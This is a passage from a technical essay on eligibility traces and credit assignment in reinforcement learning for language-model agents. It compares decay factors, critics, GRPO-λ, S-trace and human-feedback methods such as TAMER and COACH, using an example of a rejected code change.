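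The credit each turn gets also depends on when the trainer applies the verdict. If the trainer multiplies the trace by the verdict at every turn, rather than only at the last one, each turn's weight is the sum 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …, with one term for each turn from that one to the end of the episode. In a 200-turn episode with a decay factor γλ of 0.95, turn 30 gets a weight of 20, turn 190 gets 8.6, and turn 200 gets 1, so the most recent turns get the least credit. Parthasarathi and colleagues do something similar when they replace every TD error with the attempt's GRPO advantage. That rule may be reasonable, but overall it doesn't favour recent actions.

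### Turns or tokens

These decay factors apply per turn and would be useless per token. At 600 tokens per turn, an action 20,000 tokens before the end is only about 33 turns back. A decay factor of 0.99 leaves that action with 72% of its weight if applied per turn, but only about 10⁻⁸⁷ of it if applied per token. At 0.95 per token, the weight is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁶, which rounds to zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

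A half-life of 20,000 tokens requires a decay factor of 0.999965 per token, and a half-life of 200 turns, or 120,000 tokens, requires about 0.999994. Bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that many trainers use for model weights, would round both factors to 1, so the trainer should calculate the trace weights in higher precision.

Counting tokens also makes credit depend on how much the agent writes. If the agent writes a 5,000-token file at turn 100, a trace with a half-life of 20,000 tokens loses 16% of its earlier credit in that one turn, whereas a short command barely reduces it. Writing a long file should not make the choice at turn 30 less responsible for the rejection. Turns are uneven as well, since one may only list a directory while another rewrites a module, but at least each turn ends in something the agent did to the repository.

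*Turn-PPO* (2025) therefore treats the model's entire response as one action, taken in a state that contains all the earlier turns and the latest message from the environment. This gives every token in a turn the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, keep some distinction between tokens by running two recursions over the same episode, one over turns and the other over the tokens that the model emitted. The token recursion skips the environment's replies, which have no scores because the model didn't write them. The combined credit for token j of turn k is

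$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + c\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

where c is a scale that the trainer chooses, and the bar means an average over the turn. Subtracting the average lets the token recursion move credit around within a turn without changing the turn's total.

Chen and colleagues use γ = λ = 1 for tokens, so the trace doesn't decay from one token to the next. For turns they set both to 0.95, which gives a decay factor of about 0.90 and a half-life of just under seven turns. That would be far too short for the cache if the verdict were the only signal, but their method also gets a signal from a critic.

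When an episode has a single verdict, the turn is a better default unit of credit than the token, because assigning credit to individual tokens requires information about which ones mattered, and the verdict doesn't provide it.

### What a critic changes

Suppose that the agent ran a memory test at turn 40, and the output showed memory use climbing without limit. The critic's estimate of the chance of acceptance was 0.8 until then and 0.3 from then on. The reviewer rejected the change the next day. All but two of the TD errors are zero, with −0.5 at turn 40 and −0.3 at turn 200. Taking γ = 1, the table compares the resulting credit with that from a fixed baseline of 0.8 and no critic:

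| Turn | No critic, λ = 0.95 | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 0.95 | Critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (chooses the cache) | −0.0001 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 40 (runs the memory test) | −0.0002 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 100 (competent work) | −0.005 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.30 |
| 200 (writes the description) | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0.95, adding the critic increases the blame on turn 30 more than two thousandfold. The critic responds ten turns late, so the main error signal now comes at turn 40 instead of turn 200. The trace has to reach back only ten turns, and a half-life of 13.5 turns is long enough for that.

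With a perfect critic, the trace would be unnecessary, because the critic's estimate would fall at turn 30, as soon as the agent chose the cache. If the true chance of acceptance fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the TD error there would be −0.4, which is the advantage of that choice. Schulman and colleagues show that, in general, the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage when the value function is correct. They describe GAE as two operations, in which the critic first turns delayed effects of an action into more immediate ones, and the decay factor then reduces the remaining noise by giving little weight to TD errors that come much more than 1/(1−γλ) steps later.

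The table also shows that turn 40 gets more blame than turn 30 at λ = 0.95, although the memory test only revealed the problem. If the critic's estimate always drops after the test and never after the choice of cache, averaging over more episodes won't remove this error, and the model will learn not to test such a cache after choosing it. With λ = 1, turn 40 still gets −0.80 in this episode, but it would have got the same if the agent had skipped the test and the reviewer had rejected the change anyway, so the model doesn't learn to avoid testing.

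The −0.30 at turn 200 is less of a problem. If 0.3 is the true chance of acceptance at that point, three in ten such episodes end in acceptance and give the last turn +0.70. Over many episodes, the credit and blame average to about zero.

To set the decay factor, a trainer can take episodes where the reviewer said what was wrong and count the turns between the fault and the drop in the critic's estimate. If most drops come within ten turns, a half-life of 10 to 20 turns should be enough, which means a decay factor between about 0.933 and 0.966. If the estimate hardly moves until the verdict arrives, the critic isn't shortening the delay, and the figures for training without a critic apply.

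The critic must also learn from late verdicts. It can learn that a cache without a clearing step predicts rejection only if the verdict reaches its estimate at turn 30. Yuan and colleagues point out that a short trace also prevents this, because the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ for every step back when it enters the critic's training targets. They propose setting λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns directly from the final result, and to a smaller value such as 0.95 for the policy. Schulman and colleagues also trained their critic on full returns. They tried targets with λ below 1 and noticed no difference, but their robots received rewards throughout the episode.

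### Bias and variance

Choosing the decay factor means trading off variance against bias. *Variance* is how much the estimated credit varies from one episode to another, and it shrinks as episodes accumulate. *Bias* is the error that remains however many episodes the trainer collects. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful because it can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

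Lowering either γ or λ reduces variance but can add bias. Setting λ below 1 causes bias only if the critic is wrong, whereas setting γ below 1 causes it even with a perfect critic, because it changes the goal to one in which later rewards count for less. For an agent with one verdict at the end, it therefore makes sense to leave γ at 1 and control the trace's decay with λ alone.

In the experiments by Schulman and colleagues, intermediate values of λ usually worked best. For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99, with γ between 0.99 and 0.995. For the same robot learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias. These values need adjustment for agent episodes because a coding agent's turn is a very different unit from the robot's time step. Each of the robot's steps lasted a hundredth of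 a second, so a decay factor of 0.95 had a half-life of about 0.14 seconds.

A fading trace reduces variance because it gives less weight to later TD errors. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the credit is proportional to

$$1 + \lambda^2 + \lambda^4 + \dots$$

At the start of a 200-turn episode, this sum is 200 for λ = 1 and about 10 for λ = 0.95. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the lower λ when there is only one verdict, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the episode. Yuan and colleagues argue for using λ = 1 in the critic's targets on the related ground that a single final reward doesn't accumulate noise as the many rewards in a game do. However, the trainer multiplies the verdict by the sum of 200 scores, one per turn, and that sum becomes noisier as the episode gets longer.

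Arjona-Medina and colleagues analyse the trade-off for rewards that come only at the end of an episode. They first consider a table of value estimates that all start at zero and are updated one step at a time. After the first episode, only the last action's estimate has changed. The estimate for an action i steps earlier can't change before episode i, and its first update is the reward multiplied by α^(i+1), where α is the learning step size. With α = 0.1, the first update ten steps back is a hundred-billionth of the reward. An eligibility trace updates that estimate in the first episode, but with a weight of only (γλ)¹⁰. The time needed to correct bias therefore grows exponentially with the delay, with or without a trace, as long as λ is below 1.

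The alternative, *Monte Carlo* estimation, learns from full returns. This removes the bias, but any randomness late in the episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier action that could have led there. For instance, which maintainer happens to review the change affects the credit for everything the agent did. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of affected estimates grows with the distance back from the random event, exponentially at first and then linearly.

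Both results are correct, but they matter less for training agents than they seem to. The first applies to estimates that pass information back step by step, not to a critic trained directly on final verdicts. The second counts how many estimates are affected by variance but doesn't measure the size of that variance, which can't exceed 0.25 for a single accept-or-reject verdict scored 0 or 1. In the paper's experiments, learning with a trace fell exponentially behind the proposed method, which redistributes the reward to earlier actions, as the delay grew. But the experiments used λ = 0.9 throughout, which gives a half-life of fewer than seven steps without discounting. A trace with a fixed half-life is bound to do badly as the delay grows, and the experiments didn't test one whose half-life grew with the delay.

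In *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, Kimura and Kobayashi (1998) studied learning with a bad critic. Most earlier theory had dealt with traces in the critic, but they analysed a trace in the policy. In the journal version (2000), they report that the policy could learn fairly well even with a critic "hopelessly inaccurate for conventional actor-critic algorithms", though an accurate critic made learning much faster. They tested this on a simple control problem and on balancing a pole, both far easier than fixing a web application.

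Mou and colleagues note that the trace in that algorithm fades by γ alone, which is the same as setting λ = 1. The critic's intermediate estimates then cancel, so the critic serves only as a baseline. A bad baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it. A trainer who doesn't yet trust the critic should therefore start with λ near 1, and lower it only after checking the critic's estimates against verdicts on episodes it wasn't trained on.

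### What to store

Running the recursion literally would be expensive. For a model with 7 billion weights, the trace is 7 billion numbers, or 28 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and every episode in progress would need its own. A trainer with a log can use the forward form instead. Starting from the last turn, the trainer computes

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

which gives 200 numbers for the rejected change. The trainer then multiplies each turn's log-probability by its number, adds up the products, and computes the gradient of the sum. The result is the same as if the trainer had carried the full trace through the episode.

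To do this later, the trainer needs to keep:

- the complete text of the episode, including the environment's replies, so that the model can process exactly the same inputs again;
- markers for where each turn begins and which tokens the model emitted;
- the log-probability of each emitted token at the time, and the version of the model that produced it, for computing importance ratios;
- the verdict, with any comment from the reviewer.

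The log-probabilities for 120,000 tokens take up about half a megabyte. The trainer doesn't need to store the scores, because it can recompute them from the text. It can also recompute the critic's estimates, as long as it keeps the right version of the critic.

Reweighting an episode for a new decay factor or a late reviewer comment then means changing the 200 numbers and recomputing the gradient.

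The trainer should also compute the TD errors before training the critic on the new verdict. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the latest episodes perfectly, so every TD error is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With only a few dozen verdicts, a large critic could easily memorize them all. Its estimate for the rejected change would then be 0 from the first turn, and the rejection would produce no learning signal.

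## What traces have done in language-model training

Most experiments with traces on language models use mathematics problems. The model writes one long response, a program checks the final answer, and the response receives a single reward at the end. As with the rejected change, many tokens share one outcome.

Some of these experiments use a critic. Others add a trace to GRPO, which has none, and their results are much harder to interpret.

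### Long answers and a decay factor of 0.95

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO descends, trains a critic and uses generalized advantage estimation, usually with λ = 0.95 and one step per token. Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train a 32-billion-weight model on competition mathematics, and training failed. The model's answers became much shorter, and it solved 5.6% of recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO reached 35.8% in the same setup.

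Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to two faults in the critic. One arises because trainers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimates therefore rose as each answer went on, which produced a long run of positive TD errors. Most of this undeserved credit went to the earliest tokens, and the researchers blame it for the shorter answers.

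The other fault was the short trace in the critic's training targets. Almost none of the final reward reached early tokens, so the critic learned their value from its own estimates for later tokens, which were wrong.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone, on responses from a fixed model, and set its λ to 1. They then tried different values of λ for the policy:

| Policy's λ | Half-life in tokens | AIME | GPQA (science questions) | Codeforces (programming) |
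|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | none | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Setting λ to 1 did worst on all three tests, which is good evidence that a fading trace can help a language model. However, the AIME scores at λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.99 are almost the same, even though the half-life at 0.99 is five times as long. In both cases the trace covers only a small part of a long answer, so the rest of the long-range credit has to come from the critic.

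The same paper reports that removing the separate values of λ lowers the AIME score from 41.9% to 29.4%. Three of the four scores for this ablation are identical to those for λ = 1 in the table, so it may have used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, the drop is not evidence about whether a short trace in the critic does harm.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *VAPO*. Their full method scored 60% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only 33% without a separate λ for the critic and 11% without the critic's initial training.

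They also made the policy's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This method chooses λ so that the sum of the trace weights, 1/(1−λ), equals 5% of the answer's length in tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98, and one of 10,000 tokens gets λ = 0.998. Returning to a fixed λ of 0.95 lowered the score from 60% to 45%.

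Yue and colleagues introduced the formula because a fixed value of 0.95 leaves almost none of the final reward for tokens more than 100 steps back. The formula makes the trace longer for long answers, but it doesn't solve the problem for the first tokens. The weight that links the first token to the final reward is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, whatever the answer's length, so the opening still depends on the critic.

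For a 200-turn episode with one step per turn, the formula gives λ = 0.9. The choice of cache at turn 30 would then receive less than 2 parts in 100 million of the verdict directly, so the rule is unsuitable for training without a critic.

### GRPO-λ: a trace without a critic

Parthasarathi and colleagues wanted the benefits of a trace without the cost of a critic. Their method, GRPO-λ, keeps a fading trace of scores and multiplies it at every token by the GRPO advantage of the whole response. They compared it with GRPO on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using four sets of mathematics problems for training and five benchmarks for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the benchmarks and training sets:

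| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The average gain is 3 points. The 4.5-point gain in the paper's abstract is for the largest model on only one of the four training sets. On two of the others, the gain was under half a point. GRPO sometimes scored higher than every version of the new method. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, GRPO averaged 40.5%, while the eight versions of the new method scored from 29.7% to 40.1%.

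### Which tokens GRPO-λ favours

GRPO-λ applies the same advantage at every step, so the most recent tokens get the least credit, as they do when a trainer applies a verdict at every turn. In a response of T tokens, the total weight on token j is

$$w_j = \sum_{t=j}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-j} = \frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^{T-j+1}}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

This formula leaves out clipping and assumes that the policy has not changed since it generated the response. If γλ = 0, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to plain GRPO.

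Parthasarathi and colleagues call the ordinary decay "recent". They also tried a style they call "both", which keeps the weight of early tokens from fading as the trace moves on. In a separate "weight" variant, they skip the trace and multiply the loss at token t by 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …, with t terms. That sum grows with t, so this variant favours late tokens.

The next table gives the weights for a 256-token response with γλ = 0.99. The 1.5B and 3B models were trained with responses capped at 256 tokens.

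| Token | GRPO | Trace, "recent" | Trace, "both" | Weight variant, "recent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92 | 256 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 86 | 116 | 47 |
| 128 | 1 | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| 192 | 1 | 48 | 48 | 85 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 92 |

With the "recent" decay, the trace and the weight variant are mirror images. If the gains came from putting credit on the right tokens, at least one of these patterns should have hurt. But Parthasarathi and colleagues report that the two variants had similar average performance during training, and they chose the trace for its theoretical support. Their benchmark scores for the two smallest models are less tidy. The following figures are averages over the four training sets:

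| Method | λ | Favours | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | neither | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Trace, "recent" | 0.98 | early tokens | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| Trace, "recent" | 0.99 | early tokens | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Trace, "both" | 0.99 | early tokens, more strongly | 35.4 | 32.4 |
| Weight, "recent" | 0.98 | late tokens | 31.8 | 30.1 |
| Weight, "recent" | 0.99 | late tokens | 34.2 | 36.2 |

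At λ = 0.99, the variant that favours early tokens and the one that favours late tokens score within about half a point of each other, and both beat GRPO. At 0.98, the late-token variant falls below GRPO. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the emphasis on late tokens, because a λ of 0.98 spreads the weights more evenly than 0.99 does. The "both" trace helped one model and hurt the other.

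None of these rules takes account of a token's content or effect. They can help only if the tokens responsible for the outcome tend to fall in particular positions, or if the benefit has little to do with credit assignment. The paper's settings suggest two reasons the benefit might arise in the second way.

GRPO-λ changes how the model learns from failure by raising every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a failed attempt normally gets an advantage of −0.58, so this clamp removes more than four-fifths of the penalty, while the advantage of a successful attempt stays at +1.73. The paper lists the clamp among the settings specific to GRPO-λ, so the GRPO baseline apparently trained without it.

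Large trace weights also weaken GRPO's penalty on *KL divergence* relative to the reward. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In a 256-token response with γλ = 0.99, the average trace weight is about 64, but the penalty's coefficient stays at 0.04. This gives roughly the same balance between reward and penalty as GRPO without traces and with a coefficient of 0.0006. The trace therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, and Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that this may itself improve learning.

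It also makes training less stable, as the paper acknowledges. The KL divergence was higher than under GRPO throughout. The paper contradicts itself about the clamp, saying that the clamp keeps the divergence from exploding but also, under limitations, that the divergence is orders of magnitude larger with the clamp.

### S-trace and the choice of tokens

To isolate the effect of the trace, Mou and colleagues tested GRPO-λ again without the clamp or the "both" style. They used newer Qwen3 models and responses of up to 2,048 tokens, or 3,072 for the largest model. GRPO-λ did not consistently beat GRPO here. It was about half a point behind on the 1.7B model, well ahead on the 4B model, and behind again on the 8B model, where it averaged 45.3% against GRPO's 46.6%.

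The GRPO-λ paper suggests that clipping was part of the problem. PPO and GRPO ignore a token's gradient once its importance ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction of the update. GRPO-λ replaces each token's ratio with a weighted product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point. This product crosses the clipping limit more often, and the update then loses the credit that the step would have passed back to earlier tokens.

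S-trace, the method Mou and colleagues propose, makes two changes. The first is *successor reweighting*, which weights the credit passed from a later token to an earlier one by the later token's importance ratio. An earlier token can then still receive credit through its successors after clipping has removed its own contribution. This is an approximation, and they prove a bound on its error that is proportional to γλ/(1−γλ). That ratio is 9 when γλ is 0.9 and 99 when γλ is 0.99, so a long trace weakens the guarantee considerably.

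The second change is to pass credit back only to selected tokens. S-trace picks the 20% of tokens in each response with the highest *entropy*, meaning those where the model was least certain what to write next. Every token keeps its ordinary GRPO credit, and the selected ones also receive credit from later steps. Without clipping, and with the policy unchanged, a token's total weight is

$$w_j = 1 + \omega_j \sum_{t=j+1}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t-j}$$

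where ω_j is 1 for a selected token and 0 for any other. At γλ = 0.9, a selected token 50 tokens from the end gets a weight of about 10, and an unselected neighbour gets 1. Over most of a long response, S-trace therefore amounts to GRPO with about ten times the credit on uncertain tokens. Distance from the end hardly matters until the last few dozen tokens.

Mou and colleagues measured pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. S-trace beat GRPO by 1.8 points on the 1.7B model and 6.2 points on the 4B model, averaged over five benchmarks. On the 8B model, S-trace averaged 49.2% on three hard benchmarks. It trailed GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, 58.6% to 69.6%, but led on the 2025 problems, 56.6% to 41.8%.

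To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, they replaced the entropy rule with random selection. The 4B model's average fell from 64.66% to 61.06%. GRPO's average works out at about 58.5%, so random selection kept around 40% of the gain over GRPO. The other 60% seems to come from choosing better tokens. This is the best evidence from these trace experiments that it matters which tokens get the extra credit, although entropy only identifies tokens where the model was unsure, and those may not be the ones that decided the outcome.

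*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a control in which each token's credit gets a random weight between 0 and 1. A similar control would have helped with GRPO-λ. The paper also uses counterfactual tests to identify the tokens that affect the answer, then counts how many of them each credit rule ranks highly, which can't be inferred from a gain in accuracy alone.

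Large gradients again limited how long the trace could be. When every token received credit from later steps, the gradient norm reached 27.8 at λ = 0.99 and 3.2 at λ = 0.9, and training was unstable in both cases. The first norm is about 9 times the second, close to the factor of 10 that the weight formula predicts for long responses. Restricting the extra credit to 20% of tokens lowered the norm to 2.5.

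Mou and colleagues also make a preliminary comparison of uniform and recency-based credit. They treat GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses a single importance ratio for the whole response, as the uniform rule. On the 4B model, GSPO averaged 57.8%, against 60.6% for GRPO-λ at λ = 0.9 and 64.7% for S-trace. The trace methods also produced shorter responses. The term "recency" is misleading here, because although the trace fades with distance, every step carries the same advantage, so earlier tokens receive more total credit. Mou and colleagues suggest that this emphasis may help the model avoid noisy continuations. The comparison therefore does not support blaming an agent's last few turns when a reviewer rejects its work.

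### Agents with many turns

Experiments on multi-turn agents have mostly paired the trace with a critic. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on search, tool-use and automation tasks, with one reward at the end of each episode. Their trace fades once per turn. Of the values they tried, which included 0.60, λ = 0.80 worked best, giving the trace a half-life of about three turns.

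Their episodes were short, averaging eight turns in a sample of 2,048 from one search agent. With λ = 0.80, the first turn of an eight-turn episode still receives 21% of the final TD error. In a 200-turn episode with the same λ, the choice of cache at turn 30 would receive about 10⁻¹⁷ of that error.

The same sample supports counting in turns rather than tokens. For the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates, and differences between tokens within a turn for about a tenth. *ERA* (2025) compared the two units directly on agents that act in simulated households. Agents trained with a trace over turns completed 65.2% of the longer tasks, 6.4 percentage points more than those trained with a trace over tokens.

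*Turn-PPO* supports the same conclusion. On a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, a trace over turns worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, settings that halve the credit every six turns. A trace over tokens needed both set to 1, so it could not fade. GRPO often collapsed abruptly on both tasks.

An agent can also use fading credit without any change to its weights. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) describes agents that keep a memory of how much credit past actions earned. Each time the agent scores, earlier actions get credit that shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an action ten steps back gets about 60% of the full amount. The 0.95 is a chosen setting. The agent then uses the memory to adjust the probabilities of its next candidate actions. This could suit someone who has logs and verdicts but can't train the model.

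No published experiment appears to have used eligibility traces to train an agent on human verdicts. In the experiments above, the rewards came from answer checkers or the tasks themselves, and trainers could collect far more of them than any reviewer could provide. Yue and colleagues graded 8,192 responses in each round of sampling. GRPO-λ and S-trace need fewer at a time, but they calculate each advantage from five to eight graded attempts at the same problem, and the maintainer who rejected the change had only one attempt to judge.

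## Turning a human verdict into a learning signal

Before language-model agents existed, researchers trained robots and game characters on human feedback, and some used eligibility traces. A person watched the agent and pressed a button for "good" or "bad". The delay was only the person's reaction time, usually less than a second, but it was enough to interfere with learning. In a maze experiment, *DQN-TAMER* (2018) added human feedback directly to the agent's ordinary reward. This helped when the feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, the agent did about as well as one that got no human feedback.

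Anyone who uses such feedback has to decide which actions it refers to and what number to assign it. The rejected change requires the same decisions.

### TAMER: spreading credit over a reaction time

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person presses a button to judge an action, the car has already taken a few more.

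TAMER assumes that each press refers to a single action and gives every recent action a credit equal to the probability that it was the one. For an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

where f is the probability density of the person's delay. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone took every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. Later work often extends the window to 0.8 seconds. Unlike a fading trace, this window depends on how fast people react and not on a guess about what caused the outcome. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a review of the field, note that the best choice of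 f remains largely unexplored.

TAMER then fits a model that predicts the feedback for any action in any situation. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, when most earlier learning programs still cleared almost none. Some of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

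The reviewer of the pull request saw only the finished change, not turn 30, so they were not attentive in this sense. Knox and Stone leave tasks with delayed results to future work, so TAMER's way of spreading credit doesn't cover this case.

### COACH: a fixed lag and a trace

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It uses the trace recursion from the section on computing a trace, with two changes. The score entering the trace comes from d steps earlier, and the person's feedback f replaces the TD error:

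$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_{t+1}\, z_t$$

If the person gives no feedback, f is zero and the weights stay the same, but the trace continues to update. COACH has no learned critic because the person's feedback takes its place.

It can also run several traces with different decay factors and let the trainer choose between them. In the robot study, the choice of button selected the trace. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, which gives these half-lives:

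| Feedback | λ | Half-life in steps | Half-life in time | Weight 1 second back | Weight 1 minute back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.45 seconds | 29% | about 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| +4 | 0.9999 | 6,931 | 3.8 minutes | 99.8% | 83% |

The lag was six steps, or 0.2 seconds, which is at the fast end of human reaction times. The trace covers slower reactions, since an action 0.8 seconds old still has 40% of its weight at λ = 0.95.

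The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way, or stay still. The trainer used a game controller to teach it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. COACH learned all five, while TAMER, with credit spread evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned only the three simpler ones: following the ball, keeping a set distance from it, and hiding from it.

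TAMER failed to learn two behaviours, driving to the cylinder and going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. To teach the first, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. COACH's long trace strengthened the whole approach, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. TAMER's credit reached back less than a second, so it could strengthen only the end of the approach. When taught to go back and forth, TAMER learned the two halves separately but forgot part of the first while learning the second.

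This is a demonstration more than a test, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors and the results are qualitative. COACH also assigned credit further back in time and interpreted feedback differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. The results don't support a half-life of 3.8 minutes in particular either. In a two-minute session, the long trace fades by only about 30%, so a +4 gave nearly equal credit to everything the robot had done.

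The choice of buttons may be the most useful part for someone collecting verdicts. The trainer knew whether a reward was for the last moment or the whole approach, and could indicate which with one press. A reviewer could do the same by marking a rejection as "wrong approach" or "spoiled at the end". For the rejected change, the first label could set a per-turn λ of 0.9999, which assigns 98% of the verdict to the choice of cache, and the second could set 0.95, which assigns it almost none.

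### Deep COACH: stored windows

COACH uses each piece of feedback once, as it arrives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to neural networks by storing the feedback for reuse. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, cuts the agent's history into windows of at most ten steps, each ending with a piece of feedback. For every update, it draws 16 windows at random, recomputes each window's trace with the current weights, multiplies the trace by that window's feedback, and averages the results. Because the policy has changed since the agent took those actions, Deep COACH also multiplies each score by an importance ratio.

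A trainer with a log of reviewed episodes would do much the same, with each episode as one window. But Deep COACH's settings wouldn't carry over. It used λ = 0.35, so an action three steps before the end of a window gets only 4% of the credit the last action gets. Its ten-step limit would also keep only turns 191 to 200 of the episode that produced the rejected change.

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with a neural version of TAMER in the game Minecraft. Two of them trained the agents, using fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback over 10 to 15 minutes. Both methods learned to walk to a gold block, but only Deep COACH learned to patrol the edge of the room steadily. The TAMER agent often got stuck turning left and right. The researchers attribute this to its credit windows, which stretched from 0.2 to 2 seconds and overlapped, so feedback meant for one turn also reached the opposite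 one. A wide window can therefore credit the wrong action even when it includes the right one.

### Why the same action can earn praise and then blame

MacGlashan and colleagues attribute TAMER's forgetting to the way it treats feedback as a fixed property of an action. To reproduce the problem, they rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after they rewarded it once for this. TAMER had learned to predict a large total reward for staying, so a single reward lowered its estimate of that action's value. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

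To find out how people actually give feedback, they asked online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and the participant rated every step on a scale from −50 to +50. The experimenters had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it was bad (it walked straight through the green), acceptable (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run it always took the detour. These are the ratings for the first step of that run:

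| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Although the step was identical each time, participants tended to praise it if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise, so a fixed reward for each action can't describe their ratings.

An advantage can at least roughly model how a trainer's feedback changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent has three ways to speed up a page, with a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of acceptance. The middle option has an advantage of about +0.3 when the agent nearly always uses the worst option, and about −0.3 once it has learned to use the best. The best option's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising good behaviour, although fatigue may also contribute.

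The policy-gradient update needs an advantage, so if a person's feedback is already one, the trainer can multiply it by the score function directly, without a critic or a baseline. A learner that treated +0.3 and −0.3 as two measurements of a fixed reward would average them to zero, as if the option made no difference.

However, the dog ratings don't match an advantage closely. After two acceptable runs, another acceptable run is what the dog usually does, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero, but the rating was −18.3. The lowest rating should have come after good behaviour, but the mean rating then was higher than after acceptable behaviour, though not significantly. Perhaps the participants were also comparing the dog with the ideal route, or were annoyed that it hadn't improved. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour and weaker evidence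 that it equals an advantage.

### Reward, correctness or advantage

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish three things that feedback on an action might mean:

| Reading | What the number measures | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The immediate benefit of the action | Credit each action with its own feedback and all later feedback |
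| Correctness | 1 if the action is what the trainer wanted, 0 if not | Make actions marked 1 more likely |
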